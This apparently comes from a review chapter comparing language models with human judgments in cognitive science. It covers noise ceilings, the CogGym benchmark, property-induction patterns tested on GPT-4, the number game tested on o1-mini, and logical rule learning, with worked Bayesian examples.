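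A perfect model could predict the human averages better than a second group of people could, because its predictions would contain no sampling noise. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) explain in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* that its correlation with those averages could reach the square root of the corrected reliability. With a reliability of 0.75, the highest possible correlation is about 0.87 and the highest possible R² is 0.75. Researchers often mistake the reliability for the highest possible correlation, according to work by van Bree and colleagues cited in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026). That mistake makes a model look closer to the maximum than it is.

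The absence of sampling noise also explains an odd result in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026). A fine-tuned model predicted which survey questions would divide people most by ideology. Its ranking correlated at 0.47 with the ranking from half of the respondents, while the two halves' rankings correlated at only 0.35 with each other. Half of the respondents were too few to give a stable ranking, so the model's higher correlation doesn't mean it was more humanlike than the respondents.

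The ceiling also depends on the items. *VIPBench* (2026), a test of whether models judge voices as people do, has an overall reliability of 0.705. Reliability was lower for pairs of clips from a single recording, because people's judgments of those pairs hardly varied. A ceiling from one set of items therefore shouldn't serve as the standard for another.

The ceiling can be high even when individuals agree only weakly. The general form of the correction, for the average of n people's ratings, is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between two people's ratings. If r is 0.2, the average of 40 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.91. A model near this ceiling would match the group's average far more closely than a typical member does.

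A model that scores near the ceiling may still rely on different information than people do. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained several image-recognition networks to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures looked to 25 people. Several reached about 80% of the ceiling. But when the researchers mapped which parts of each picture influenced the predictions, the maps generally agreed only weakly across networks. One family of networks mostly tracked image quality. The networks couldn't all have been using the same cues as people, and their scores didn't show which ones were, if any.

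### CogGym: 50 models on 258 experiments

The largest comparison of this kind, *CogGym* (September 2026), contains 258 experiments from 100 published papers, supplied by more than 30 laboratories. An AI agent drafted a specification to convert each experiment to a common format, and a researcher compared the result with the original and sent back corrections. The team then ran each of 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, ten times on every trial.

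The table shows the best results in each medium. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest R² in all three, although few other models could take the video experiments. The bottom three rows give the distance between response distributions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| | Text | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| R², human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
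| R², random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Distance, best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Distance, human reference | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Distance, random answers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The models score far above chance but far below the human reference. The reference for R² is the square of the corrected reliability, which is roughly what a second group of the same size would score. A noise-free model could do slightly better, with an R² of about 0.96 on text. The human and model rows cover different sets of experiments, because the researchers could calculate the reference only where they had enough individual answers. On the 179 experiments that met this condition, the best R² was almost unchanged for text (0.60, from Grok 4.3) but fell to 0.23 for video, so the gap on video is wider than it appears in the table.

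Larger models resembled people more. Among models with downloadable weights, the correlation between size and R² on text was 0.81. Llama 3.2 scored 0.10 with 1 billion parameters and 0.25 with 3 billion, while Llama 3.1 scored 0.35 with 8 billion and 0.48 with 70 billion. With size controlled for, a later release date made no significant difference on text or images, though it did on video. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.52 on text, and its GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 0.51, although scores on mathematics, science and programming tests rose steeply over the same period. Even Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on human behavior in psychological experiments, scored only 0.42.

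Repeated answers from one model varied too little, with 72% of the variation found among people for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% for Claude Opus. For the distances in the table, the researchers therefore asked each model to estimate how a group of people would respond. When they used Gemini's own repeated answers instead, its median distance on text rose from 0.11 to 0.29, about the same as for an even spread over all possible answers. The published distances thus measure how well a model predicts people's answers, not how closely its own answers match theirs.

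### Why the models scored below people

Low scores could also come from unreliable human data or from mistakes in converting the experiments. To test this, *CogGym* reran 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new participants. Their averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62 on the same experiments. Neither noise nor faulty conversion can explain most of that gap. But 0.84 is well below the reference values in the table. New participants recruited in a different way may differ from the original ones, whereas two halves of one sample were recruited in the same way and in the same year. A fresh sample is therefore a more realistic standard, and Gemini matched the original data better than the new participants did in three of the 15 experiments.

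Models' answers might also differ from people's because people make more mistakes. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy. On these, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini also resembled people more on the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them (a correlation of 0.72), the opposite of what this explanation predicts. With 11 experiments, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.93. The team had also deliberately chosen tasks that people do well, which left models little room to do better, so the result may not hold for tasks where people often go wrong. Many of the other experiments involve judgments that have no correct answer, such as how much someone is to blame, so models can't be more accurate than people on them.

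Contamination would normally raise scores, so it is a concern where the models succeeded. The researchers showed models the anonymized materials of 175 experiments and asked them to name the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29, and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. How close Gemini came to the right title was not significantly correlated with how well it matched the human answers (a correlation of 0.11). This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the data are compatible with a modest effect and a model may have learned a paper's findings without being able to recall its title.

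*CogGym* covers commonsense reasoning in general, including what other people know, who caused an accident and whether an action is wrong. Induction is only one part of it. It includes concept learning, such as the number game, in which people see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. Across the 15 experiments that the team reran, Gemini's R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.95, and fit sometimes varied greatly even between experiments from the same paper. An average of 0.59 on text is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do on any particular kind of induction.

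## Checking for known patterns in human judgments: property induction

An overall agreement score mixes many kinds of judgment. To learn more about how a model reaches its answers, researchers can check for a behavioral signature, a specific pattern of judgments that one account of reasoning predicts and rival accounts do not. Many candidate signatures come from property induction, which means inferring that a property of one category, such as cats, also holds for another, such as lions.

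### The task and the main patterns

Psychologists usually choose a property that people know almost nothing about, such as having sesamoid bones, or call it "property P", so people have to rely on what they know about the categories. The premises are the statements people are told to accept. An argument is specific if its conclusion is about a category at the same level as those in the premises (from robins to sparrows) and general if its conclusion is about a broader one (from robins to all birds).

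*Category-based induction* (Osherson, Smith and colleagues, 1990) describes 13 patterns in people's judgments. Eleven compare a stronger argument with a weaker one. The table gives eight examples. Three of the patterns (monotonicity, diversity and non-monotonicity) have both a specific and a general version.

| Pattern | Stronger argument | Weaker argument |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robins, bluejays → sparrows | robins, bluejays → geese |
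| Typicality | robins → all birds | penguins → all birds |
| Specificity | bluejays, falcons → all birds | bluejays, falcons → all animals |
| Monotonicity | sparrows, eagles, hawks → all birds | sparrows, eagles → all birds |
| Diversity | hippos, hamsters → all mammals | hippos, rhinos → all mammals |
| Non-monotonicity | flies → bees | flies, orangutans → bees |
| Asymmetry | mice → bats | bats → mice |
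| Inclusion fallacy | robins → all birds | robins → ostriches |

Monotonicity means that an extra premise strengthens an argument, which usually happens when all the premises come from the same group. An extra premise from a different group can weaken the argument, which is called non-monotonicity. People commit the inclusion fallacy when they judge a conclusion about all birds more likely than the same conclusion about ostriches. This is an error because if all birds have a property, ostriches have it too.

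### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson and colleagues explained these patterns with a single formula:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity is how similar the conclusion category is to the premise category most like it. Coverage is how well the premises represent the smallest category that contains both them and the conclusion. It is calculated by averaging, over the members of that category, each member's similarity to the nearest premise. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. For a general argument, coverage alone can serve as the strength.

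Coverage explains why people judge arguments with more diverse premises to be stronger. Suppose the only mammals are hippos, rhinos, hamsters and mice. In this invented example, hippos and rhinos have a similarity of 0.8, as do hamsters and mice, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. If the premises are about hippos and rhinos, the four animals' similarities to their nearest premise are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so coverage, which is the average, is 0.6. If the premises are about hippos and hamsters, the similarities are 1, 0.8, 1 and 0.8, and coverage rises to 0.9.

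Non-monotonicity occurs because a new premise can widen the category that the premises must cover. In the argument from flies to bees, again with invented numbers, the similarity is 0.8 and flies cover insects at 0.7, so with α at 0.5 the strength is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. Adding orangutans leaves the similarity at 0.8, because flies are still the nearest premise to bees. But the smallest category containing flies, orangutans and bees is animals, which flies and orangutans cover poorly. If coverage falls to 0.4, the strength falls to 0.6.

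The formula also produces the inclusion fallacy. Suppose robins have a coverage of 0.6 for birds but a similarity to ostriches of only 0.2. The argument from robins to all birds has a strength of 0.6, while the argument from robins to ostriches has a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The formula produces asymmetry too. The similarity between mice and bats is the same in both directions, but the argument from mice to bats is stronger than the reverse because mice resemble more of the other mammals and so cover the category better.

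### How GPT-3 and GPT-4 compared with people

Han, Ransom and colleagues (2022), in *Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models*, tested whether GPT-3 shows these patterns. For example, they told the model that dogs have property P and asked whether bears do. They used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the model's rating of the argument. For each pattern, they generated 100 pairs of arguments about animals. GPT-3 showed six of the eleven patterns to some degree, including similarity, typicality and specific non-monotonicity, but it did not show diversity.

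They then checked whether GPT-3 lacked the relevant knowledge of animals or failed to use it. They measured how close together GPT-3's vectors (lists of numbers) for animal names were, and used the results as the similarity scores in the similarity-coverage model. For 36 arguments about horses from the 1990 research, the model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with human rankings. This was almost as high as with human similarity ratings (0.95), and much higher than for GPT-3's own ratings of the arguments. So GPT-3 seemed to have much of the necessary information without using it as people do. For arguments about all mammals, the correlation was only 0.49 with GPT-3's vectors, compared with 0.87 with human similarity ratings.

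Han and colleagues also compared GPT-3's predecessors, found that the larger ones did no better, and concluded that making the model larger was unlikely to help. GPT-4, released in March 2023, soon cast doubt on this conclusion, though its training also differed from GPT-3's. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 against new human data. For each of the eleven patterns, they built 24 pairs of arguments each about mammals, birds and vehicles, for a total of 792 pairs.

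The researchers recruited 120 people online and excluded ten who failed at least two of four attention checks. Each remaining participant saw 66 pairs of arguments and rated which argument in each pair was stronger on a six-point scale, which gave about nine judgments per pair. GPT-4 judged every pair once with each of four prompts. The published results are from the most successful prompt, which told GPT-4 that it was an expert and asked it to write down its reasoning before answering. The participants received neither instruction, so the comparison somewhat favors GPT-4.

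The table shows the number of domains, out of three, in which each group significantly preferred the argument that the theory predicts to be stronger. "Reversed" means the group significantly preferred the other argument.

| Pattern | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 | 3 |
| Typicality | 3 | 3 |
| Specificity | 3 | 3 |
| Monotonicity, general | 3 | 3 |
| Monotonicity, specific | 1 | 3 |
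| Diversity, general | 0 (1 reversed) | 2 |
| Diversity, specific | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 |
| Non-monotonicity, general | 3 | 2 |
| Non-monotonicity, specific | 2 | 0 (3 reversed) |
| Asymmetry | 1 | 0 |
| Inclusion fallacy | 1 | 0 (1 reversed) |

Small differences in this table mean little. With 24 pairs per domain, a preference is significant if at least 18 go the same way, so a single pair can change a count from 2 to 3. The mismatch on specific non-monotonicity is larger. GPT-4 strongly preferred the argument with the extra premise in all three domains, while people preferred the one without it in two. In its reasoning, GPT-4 often wrote that additional examples make a conclusion stronger. GPT-3.5 did much worse overall, showing the predicted preference in only two of the 33 combinations of pattern and domain, and often seemed to respond to the order of the arguments.

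The participants showed no diversity effect. Han and colleagues suggest that the variety of items in the experiment may have obscured the differences within each pair. If they had compared GPT-4 only with the 1990 findings, they would have counted its preference for diverse premises as humanlike, even though their own participants did not share it. Researchers should therefore check for a pattern in their own participants before they look for it in a model.

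In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments from 0 to 100. There were 1,168 arguments, with one or two premises each. On specific arguments, GPT-4's ratings tracked people's nearly as well as the similarity-coverage model did when it used human similarity ratings. GPT-4 was better on vehicles and slightly worse on mammals and birds. On general arguments GPT-4 did less well than GPT-3.5, and for arguments from one mammal to all mammals its ratings were uncorrelated with people's. (People's ratings of general arguments with two premises were too inconsistent to support any comparison.)

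Han and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's further training on human feedback made it less likely to draw conclusions that go beyond the stated facts. They did not test this directly, but the chat version of GPT-3.5, which had similar training, also did poorly on general arguments. Almost a quarter of its responses to those arguments mentioned neutrality or suggested that the answer was difficult to determine. If the suspicion is right, the low correlation is partly a performance problem and doesn't show that GPT-4 represents mammals differently from how people do.

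### How people think someone chose the premises

In the similarity-coverage model, non-monotonicity arises because the added premise brings in a wider category. Another explanation is that people treat the premises as hints from someone helpful. A person who knows that all birds have a property and wants to convey this might mention crows and peacocks but would be unlikely to add rabbits. If they mention rabbits, the property probably isn't specific to birds.

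Navarro, Dry and Lee's *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* describes two extreme assumptions about where examples come from. Under strong sampling, someone deliberately picked the examples because they have the property. Under weak sampling, the examples came up for unrelated reasons and turned out to have it. The choice of examples carries information only under strong sampling, and this is the basis of the size principle in the next section. Under weak sampling, another positive example will normally leave the conclusion at least as likely as before.

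The two explanations of non-monotonicity make different predictions about some arguments. Suppose the premise is that tigers have a property and the conclusion is that all mammals do. If lions are added as a second premise, the smallest category that includes all the animals is still mammals. Every mammal is at least as similar to its closest premise animal as before, so coverage can't fall, and the similarity-coverage model predicts that the argument will not get weaker. If people assume that the informant is trying to be helpful, the argument should get weaker, because someone who wanted to show that all mammals have a property would be unlikely to pick two big cats. Medin, Coley and colleagues (2003) report a similar case in *A Relevance Theory of Induction*. The argument from brown bears to buffalo is stronger than the argument from brown bears, polar bears and grizzly bears to buffalo.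 All the animals are mammals, so coverage doesn't explain the drop, but naming three kinds of bear suggests that the property is specific to bears.

Experiments support the idea that these assumptions matter. In *Leaping to conclusions*, Ransom, Perfors and Navarro (2016) combined similarity with assumptions about sampling in one mathematical model, and found that changing people's beliefs about where the premises came from changes how they respond to additional premises. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) report in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* that the diversity effect also depends on the belief that a helpful agent selected the evidence.

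This makes GPT-4's failure harder to interpret. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not reason about how the premises came about. But the instructions didn't say who had chosen the facts, and if nobody had, it would be reasonable to treat more examples as strengthening a conclusion. GPT-4's answers may reflect an assumption of weak sampling, while people assumed that a helpful informant had chosen the facts.

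A researcher could separate these possibilities by stating how the examples were chosen. In one version, a zoologist who knows which animals have the property picks examples to teach the solver. In the other, a computer picks animals at random and a laboratory finds the property in each. If adding orangutans lowers the model's rating only in the first version, the model can take into account how the examples were chosen, and differs from people only in what it assumes by default. If the rating rises equally in both, the model is probably ignoring how they were chosen.

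### Which patterns are diagnostic

A pattern in a model's judgments is good evidence that the model reasons as people do only if it meets three conditions. Plausible rival accounts must predict a different pattern. The pattern must not simply be the correct answer, because any competent solver would then produce it. And the training text must not describe the pattern, because the model could then reproduce the description.

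The rival accounts of a model's judgments should include simple rules, such as counting premises. Psychologists comparing theories of human reasoning can assume that their participants know what a bird is and are not just counting premises, but researchers can't assume either about a model.

Similarity and typicality do badly on the first condition, because almost any solver that knows which animals are alike will produce them, whatever it does with that knowledge. Heit's *Features of Similarity and Category-Based Induction* applies a different model, based on the features that categories share, to these two patterns and to asymmetry and diversity. Finding similarity and typicality in GPT-4 therefore doesn't show that it uses anything like the similarity-coverage formula.

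However, carefully chosen items can make even a similarity effect more informative. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, compared two accounts of how a solver extends a property from a category to its members. The solver may use stored knowledge of what belongs to the category, or it may only judge how similar the two things are. The two accounts usually predict the same answer, but bees score as more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins do (0.82) on a measure based on human judgments. A solver that uses only similarity should therefore, when told that birds are "daxable" (an invented word), extend the property to bees more readily than to penguins.

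Four small models released in 2023 and 2024, from the Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, mostly answered according to category membership. Across 4,032 pairs chosen with this similarity measure, they answered yes for members and no for non-members 79% to 85% of the time, where chance was 50%. But their tendency to answer yes also correlated with similarity (0.59 to 0.68), so neither category membership nor similarity was a sufficient explanation alone. People show a similar mixture. They agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but extend properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins.

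Specificity fails the second condition. Whatever is true of all animals is true of all birds, so logic alone is enough to rank the two arguments correctly. Monotonicity is hardly better, because a solver that counts premises will show it. GPT-4 showed specific monotonicity more consistently than people did and reversed specific non-monotonicity, as a solver that counts premises would. But it showed general non-monotonicity for mammals and birds, so it can't have been only counting premises.

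Diversity is a poor signature of human reasoning because varied evidence is often better evidence, so a solver may prefer it because that is correct, and because people show the effect unreliably. Asymmetry is a better signature in principle, since a solver that relies only on how similar two animals are should rate an argument equally strong in both directions, and logic doesn't favor either. But the effect is small, and Han and colleagues' participants showed it clearly only for birds, so a test would need many items.

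Non-monotonicity is the best candidate of the eleven patterns, because logic doesn't require it and a solver that counted premises would show the opposite. But the test needs a control, since extra text might lower a model's rating merely by distracting it. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tested seven medium-sized models on general statements about kinds and found that they failed to reason consistently when the researchers added supporting or even unrelated examples. A test that adds orangutans to flies should therefore have a separate version that adds another insect, such as wasps, instead. If both additions lower the rating, the model isn't showing the human pattern.

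Some patterns from later research separate the accounts more sharply. People find the argument from bananas to monkeys stronger than the argument from mice to monkeys, although mice are far more like monkeys. This is apparently because monkeys eat bananas and could acquire the property that way. Any account based only on similarity predicts the reverse. Judgments can also depend on the property. People consider goldfish a better basis than wolves for conclusions about sharks' anatomy, but not about their behavior. The similarity-coverage formula has no term for the property, so it can't explain the difference. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 a handful of such examples, it seemed sensitive to causal links but likely to struggle with many of the property effects.

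None of the published patterns clearly meets the third condition. *Category-based induction* is a famous paper, and the training data of GPT-4 and later models almost certainly include discussions of it. This weakens the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. GPT-4's training data probably described non-monotonicity, and the model still got the specific version backward, so training on descriptions of a pattern evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it.

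### Whether a model should share a human fallacy

The inclusion fallacy differs from the other patterns because a model can match people only by making a mistake. Whether the model should make that mistake depends on the claim being tested. A response-pattern claim implies that the model will make it wherever people do. The fallacy is especially useful evidence for testing a process claim, because a solver that relies on similarity and coverage will produce it and one that reasons correctly will not. But someone who wants reliable information about birds from a model has no reason to want the fallacy, and Han and colleagues doubt that it is an appropriate target for AI models.

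Their results also show why claims about "the human fallacy" need checking against human data. The participants showed the fallacy clearly only for vehicles and were about evenly split on birds. GPT-4 significantly preferred the logically stronger argument for birds, but this did not contradict a clear human preference. On this evidence, a model that committed the fallacy consistently would have been less humanlike than one that did so occasionally.

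The wording of the conclusion also matters. "Birds have property P" is a generic, meaning a general statement that allows exceptions, like "birds fly". A person could reasonably find it more likely than the claim that ostriches have the property, since ostriches might be an exception. The preference is a fallacy only if the conclusion is "all birds have property P", so a test has to include the word "all" and check that the solver takes it literally.

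### Tests on newer models

Apparently no one has published a test of all eleven patterns on the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. GPT-4's failure is a result for a 2023 model, and current models may well behave differently. The more recent studies mostly examine one pattern at a time, often in small models with public weights.

One of them concerns generics. Adults and children aged four and over are most likely to extend a new property to a particular bear if they hear that "all bears" have it, less likely if they hear that "bears" have it, and least likely if they hear that "some bears" do. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with models that process both pictures and text. As in the original experiment, they first checked that each model could recognize the animals and understood "all" and "some". They tested ten models with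 2 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Two passed both checks robustly, and both showed the same order as people.

Ranking "all" above "some" is close to being the correct answer, but logic doesn't settle whether the generic belongs between them, so the generic is the more interesting case. Other evidence is less favorable. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models, including frontier models of the time, struggled to distinguish generic statements from universal ones. Its tasks concerned default reasoning, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception turns up. AI researchers also call this "non-monotonic", but it differs from the orangutan pattern, where the extra premise is another positive example and contradicts nothing. In the 2025 study, asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 11%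 on average among those that had done well without it. Since the best prompt for GPT-4 in the pairs experiment asked for written reasoning, a new test of Osherson's patterns should try prompts with and without it.

The contamination problem is easier to solve when researchers control part of the training. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a hierarchy, so that close relatives shared more properties. They mixed sentences about single entities and properties into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of models from 2023 and 2024, but never described the hierarchy. They gave one entity an extra property that its nearest relative never had in the training text. They then measured the probability the model assigned to that property for the relative, and compared it with the probability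 of properties that belonged to more distant entities.

The models assigned a higher probability to the close relative's property, which is the similarity pattern. When the researchers removed the shared properties that defined the hierarchy, the difference disappeared. Memory of real animals or of psychology papers can't explain this result, because no earlier text mentioned the entities. Given the same amount of new data, larger models showed a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that larger models memorize individual facts quickly and so have less need to learn the categories behind them. In the Pythia family, the larger models did memorize faster.

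The experiment had no human participants, and similarity is among the least diagnostic patterns. It also tested what models learn through changes to their weights, whereas Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 its premises in the prompt. But the same method could test a more diagnostic pattern. A researcher could put facts about invented species into the training text, then add a premise about a distant species in the prompt and see whether that premise weakens a conclusion about close relatives.

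## Comparing generalization from a few examples with explicit cognitive models

Some theories of induction give numerical predictions of how readily people will accept each new case after seeing any given set of examples. Researchers can calculate how far people's answers and a language model's answers each differ from these predictions. They can then remove one part of the theory at a time to see which parts each set of answers depends on. The standard example is a theory that Joshua Tenenbaum developed in the late 1990s for a task called the number game.

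### The number game

A participant sees one or more numbers from 1 to 100 that belong to a hidden concept, and judges whether other numbers belong to it too. All the examples belong to the concept, so they can't rule out a broad one such as "all numbers". People still narrow the possibilities quickly. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) reports ratings from eight of Tenenbaum's participants. After seeing only 16, they considered 64 about 50% likely to belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain about other powers of two, thought that even numbers such as 24 might belong, and considered odd numbers such as 23 extremely unlikely.

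Tenenbaum's model treats these judgments as Bayesian inference, which weighs each hypothesis by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it accounts for the examples. A hypothesis is a set of numbers. Some hypotheses are mathematical, such as multiples of ten, and others are intervals, such as the numbers from 20 to 30. The original model had more than 5,000. The prior is the plausibility of a hypothesis, h, before any examples. The likelihood is the probability of getting the examples by drawing numbers at random from h:

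P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if h contains all n examples, and 0 otherwise

Here |h| is how many numbers h contains. Smaller hypotheses have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows with every example. This is the size principle, which captures the intuition that 16, 8, 2 and 64 would be a strange coincidence if the concept were just "even numbers".

The posterior is the plausibility of each hypothesis after the examples. The model calculates it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the total of these products so that the posteriors add up to 1. The probability that a new number belongs is the sum of the posteriors of all the hypotheses that contain it. This step is called hypothesis averaging because the model combines the hypotheses instead of choosing one.

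Suppose there are only two hypotheses, the 50 even numbers and the six powers of two from 2 to 64, and that "even numbers" is ten times as plausible beforehand. After 16 alone, their weights are:

even numbers: 10 × 1/50 = 0.2

powers of two: 1 × 1/6 ≈ 0.167

Since 24 is even but not a power of two, it belongs with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.167), or about 0.55. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the weights are:

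even numbers: 10 × (1/50)⁴ = 0.0000016

powers of two: 1 × (1/6)⁴ ≈ 0.00077

The probability for 24 falls to about 0.002. Each example multiplies the odds in favor of powers of two by 50/6, or about 8, so four examples easily outweigh a prior of 10 to 1 against them.

Tenenbaum's participants were less sure than this that 24 didn't belong. After seeing 16, they were also less than certain that 64 belonged, whereas the two-hypothesis version gives 64 a probability of 1 because both hypotheses contain it. People evidently consider other possibilities, such as numbers close to 16, which is why the full model needs thousands of hypotheses.

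Averaging matters most when the examples are ambiguous. Suppose the examples are 15, 39 and 35. Then 41 belongs if the concept is odd numbers, but not if it is the numbers from 10 to 40. If "odd numbers" is again ten times as plausible beforehand, the weights are 10/50³ and 1/31³, and a solver that averages gives 41 a 0.70 probability of belonging. A solver that used only the better hypothesis would accept 41 with certainty. Both solvers rank "odd numbers" first, so they differ only in the strength of their answers. Models may well overcommit in this way, since in *CogGym* their repeated answers to a question varied less than the answers of different people.

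### How o1-mini compared with people

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) used Tenenbaum's model to compare people with o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The human data came from a public collection of 255 sets of one to four example numbers, with yes or no answers from at least nine people per set. Bazigaran and Sohn asked o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100 for each set, and repeated this ten times. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the Bayesian predictions separately for people's answers and o1-mini's, where a lower value means a closer match.

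The table shows the average divergence from the standard Bayesian model and from four variations on it.

| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Settings fitted to each solver | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Single most plausible hypothesis, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Hypothesis with the highest likelihood, no prior or averaging | 0.66 | 0.42 |

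One fitted parameter was the share of the prior given to mathematical rules rather than intervals. The best-fitting value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, so including intervals did not improve the fit to o1-mini's answers.

Averaging clearly matters for people, because the fit becomes much worse without it. The size principle is more doubtful, because removing it made the standard model fit people slightly better, even though it is one of the best-known parts of the theory. This would make sense if the participants assumed weak sampling, because the likelihood then doesn't depend on the size of the hypothesis.

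The version that best fits o1-mini picks the smallest hypothesis containing all the examples. When there is only one example, that hypothesis contains only that number. o1-mini behaved similarly. Given only 15, it accepted little besides 15, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples of 5. With more examples o1-mini came closer to the standard model, and with four it was about as close as people were. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that people can generalize from one example and o1-mini mostly can't, because it relies on likelihood alone. But even the best version for o1-mini has a divergence of 0.42, which is a worse fit than the standard model achieves for people. All five versions describe o1-mini's answers poorly, so the fact that this one fits best is weak evidence about how o1-mini reaches them.

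### What yes or no answers can hide

The prompts encouraged o1-mini to answer directly with yes or no. Suppose that after seeing 15, a solver gives 20 a 0.3 probability of belonging. If it has to say yes or no, the sensible answer is no, and it will give that answer in all ten runs. Nine people with the same average belief will probably differ a little, so that two or three of them say yes. The human average then looks like a graded judgment and the model's average looks like no generalization at all, even if the underlying beliefs are the same.

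If this explanation is right, the problem should also fade as examples accumulate. After one example, many hypotheses are still plausible and few new numbers are more likely than not to belong. After four, most probabilities are near 0 or 1, so rounding them to yes or no changes little. Either rounding or an inability to generalize from one example would therefore produce the improvement that Bazigaran and Sohn found between one example and four. A researcher could separate the two by asking the model for a percentage or measuring the probability it assigns to "yes".

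Ellis had already done the latter with GPT-4, using Tenenbaum's original data and adjusting the probabilities to match the human scale as well as possible, but GPT-4's judgments were still very different from people's. Rounding therefore can't explain every such failure, although models trained to follow instructions may also assign extreme probabilities to their answers.

Bazigaran and Sohn do not report a human ceiling. With as few as nine people per set, some of the 0.36 must be noise. The several other models they tested did worse than o1-mini. DeepSeek-V3 mostly accepted only the examples, and LLaMA-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly every number. All the models they tested date from 2024, and nobody has shown whether current models still have the weakness with single examples.

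### Learning logical rules for an invented word

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) applied Bayesian inference to more complex concepts. They assumed that people build concepts in a "language of thought" from basic elements such as "blue", "not", "or" and "every". A grammar determines which combinations are possible, and shorter combinations have a higher prior probability.

The experiment taught people an invented word, "wudsy". Participants saw a set of one to five objects that varied in size, color and shape, and picked those they thought were wudsy. They then saw the right answers and moved on to the next set, with the earlier sets still on the screen. The experiment used 112 different rules for what the word meant, with 25 sets for each rule, and 1,596 people took part. For 34 of the rules, such as "circle or blue", participants could judge each object alone, while for the other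 78, such as "same color as another object", the answer depended on the rest of the set.

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models verbal descriptions of these objects in four experiments. The first tested ten models as released, including GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and several versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. On the last quarter of the objects, when most of the learning is over, people were right 83.5% of the time, compared with 84.0% for Gemma-7B, 81.5% for Mixtral and 81.3% for GPT-4. These results support the accuracy claim for models that are now two or three years old.

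In the second experiment, GPT-4 also had to state its rule each time. On the 34 simpler rules, its answers agreed with its stated rule for 96.3% of the objects. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44% of cases, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. GPT-4 found none of the 78 harder rules. Its final rules combined features of earlier examples and never referred to the rest of the set. When the true rule was "the unique object that is a blue circle", its final rule was "small blue circle", which is right for 98% of the labeled objects. The original participants described their rules too vaguely to analyze, so it is unknown whether people do the same.

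The third experiment, which compared answers object by object, provides the strongest evidence of human-likeness. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B so that its probability of answering "True" matched the share of people who had called each object wudsy. They then tested it on new sequences of objects for the same rules. The fine-tuned model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in human answers, more than the Bayesian models did. It often made mistakes at the same points as people, typically when a new object contradicted the best rule so far. The close match doesn't come just from learning the rules well, because a second copy, fine-tuned on the correct answers instead, was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation.

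In the fourth experiment, Loo and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned model had memorized how people respond to each rule. They fine-tuned Gemma on 92 of the rules and tested it on the other 20. It matched people about as well as it had when trained on all 112. However, those 20 rules used the same elements as the 92. On two rules of a new kind, about whether an object has the most or least common color in its set, the fine-tuning made almost no difference.

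Loo and colleagues conclude that language models fit people's answers at least as well as a Bayesian language of thought does, which is fair for the fine-tuned Gemma. Fine-tuning it was reasonable, since the Bayesian models also had settings fitted to human data. But the Bayesian model used for comparison has 28 basic elements and a few settings for noise and memory, whereas fine-tuning adjusted about 2% of Gemma's 7 billion weights. A model that flexible can learn general habits in human answers, such as a preference for simple features, without forming hypotheses as people do. The result supports a response-pattern claim about a model trained on human responses, but is weaker evidence about Gemma as Google released it.

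### Why the two studies point in different directions

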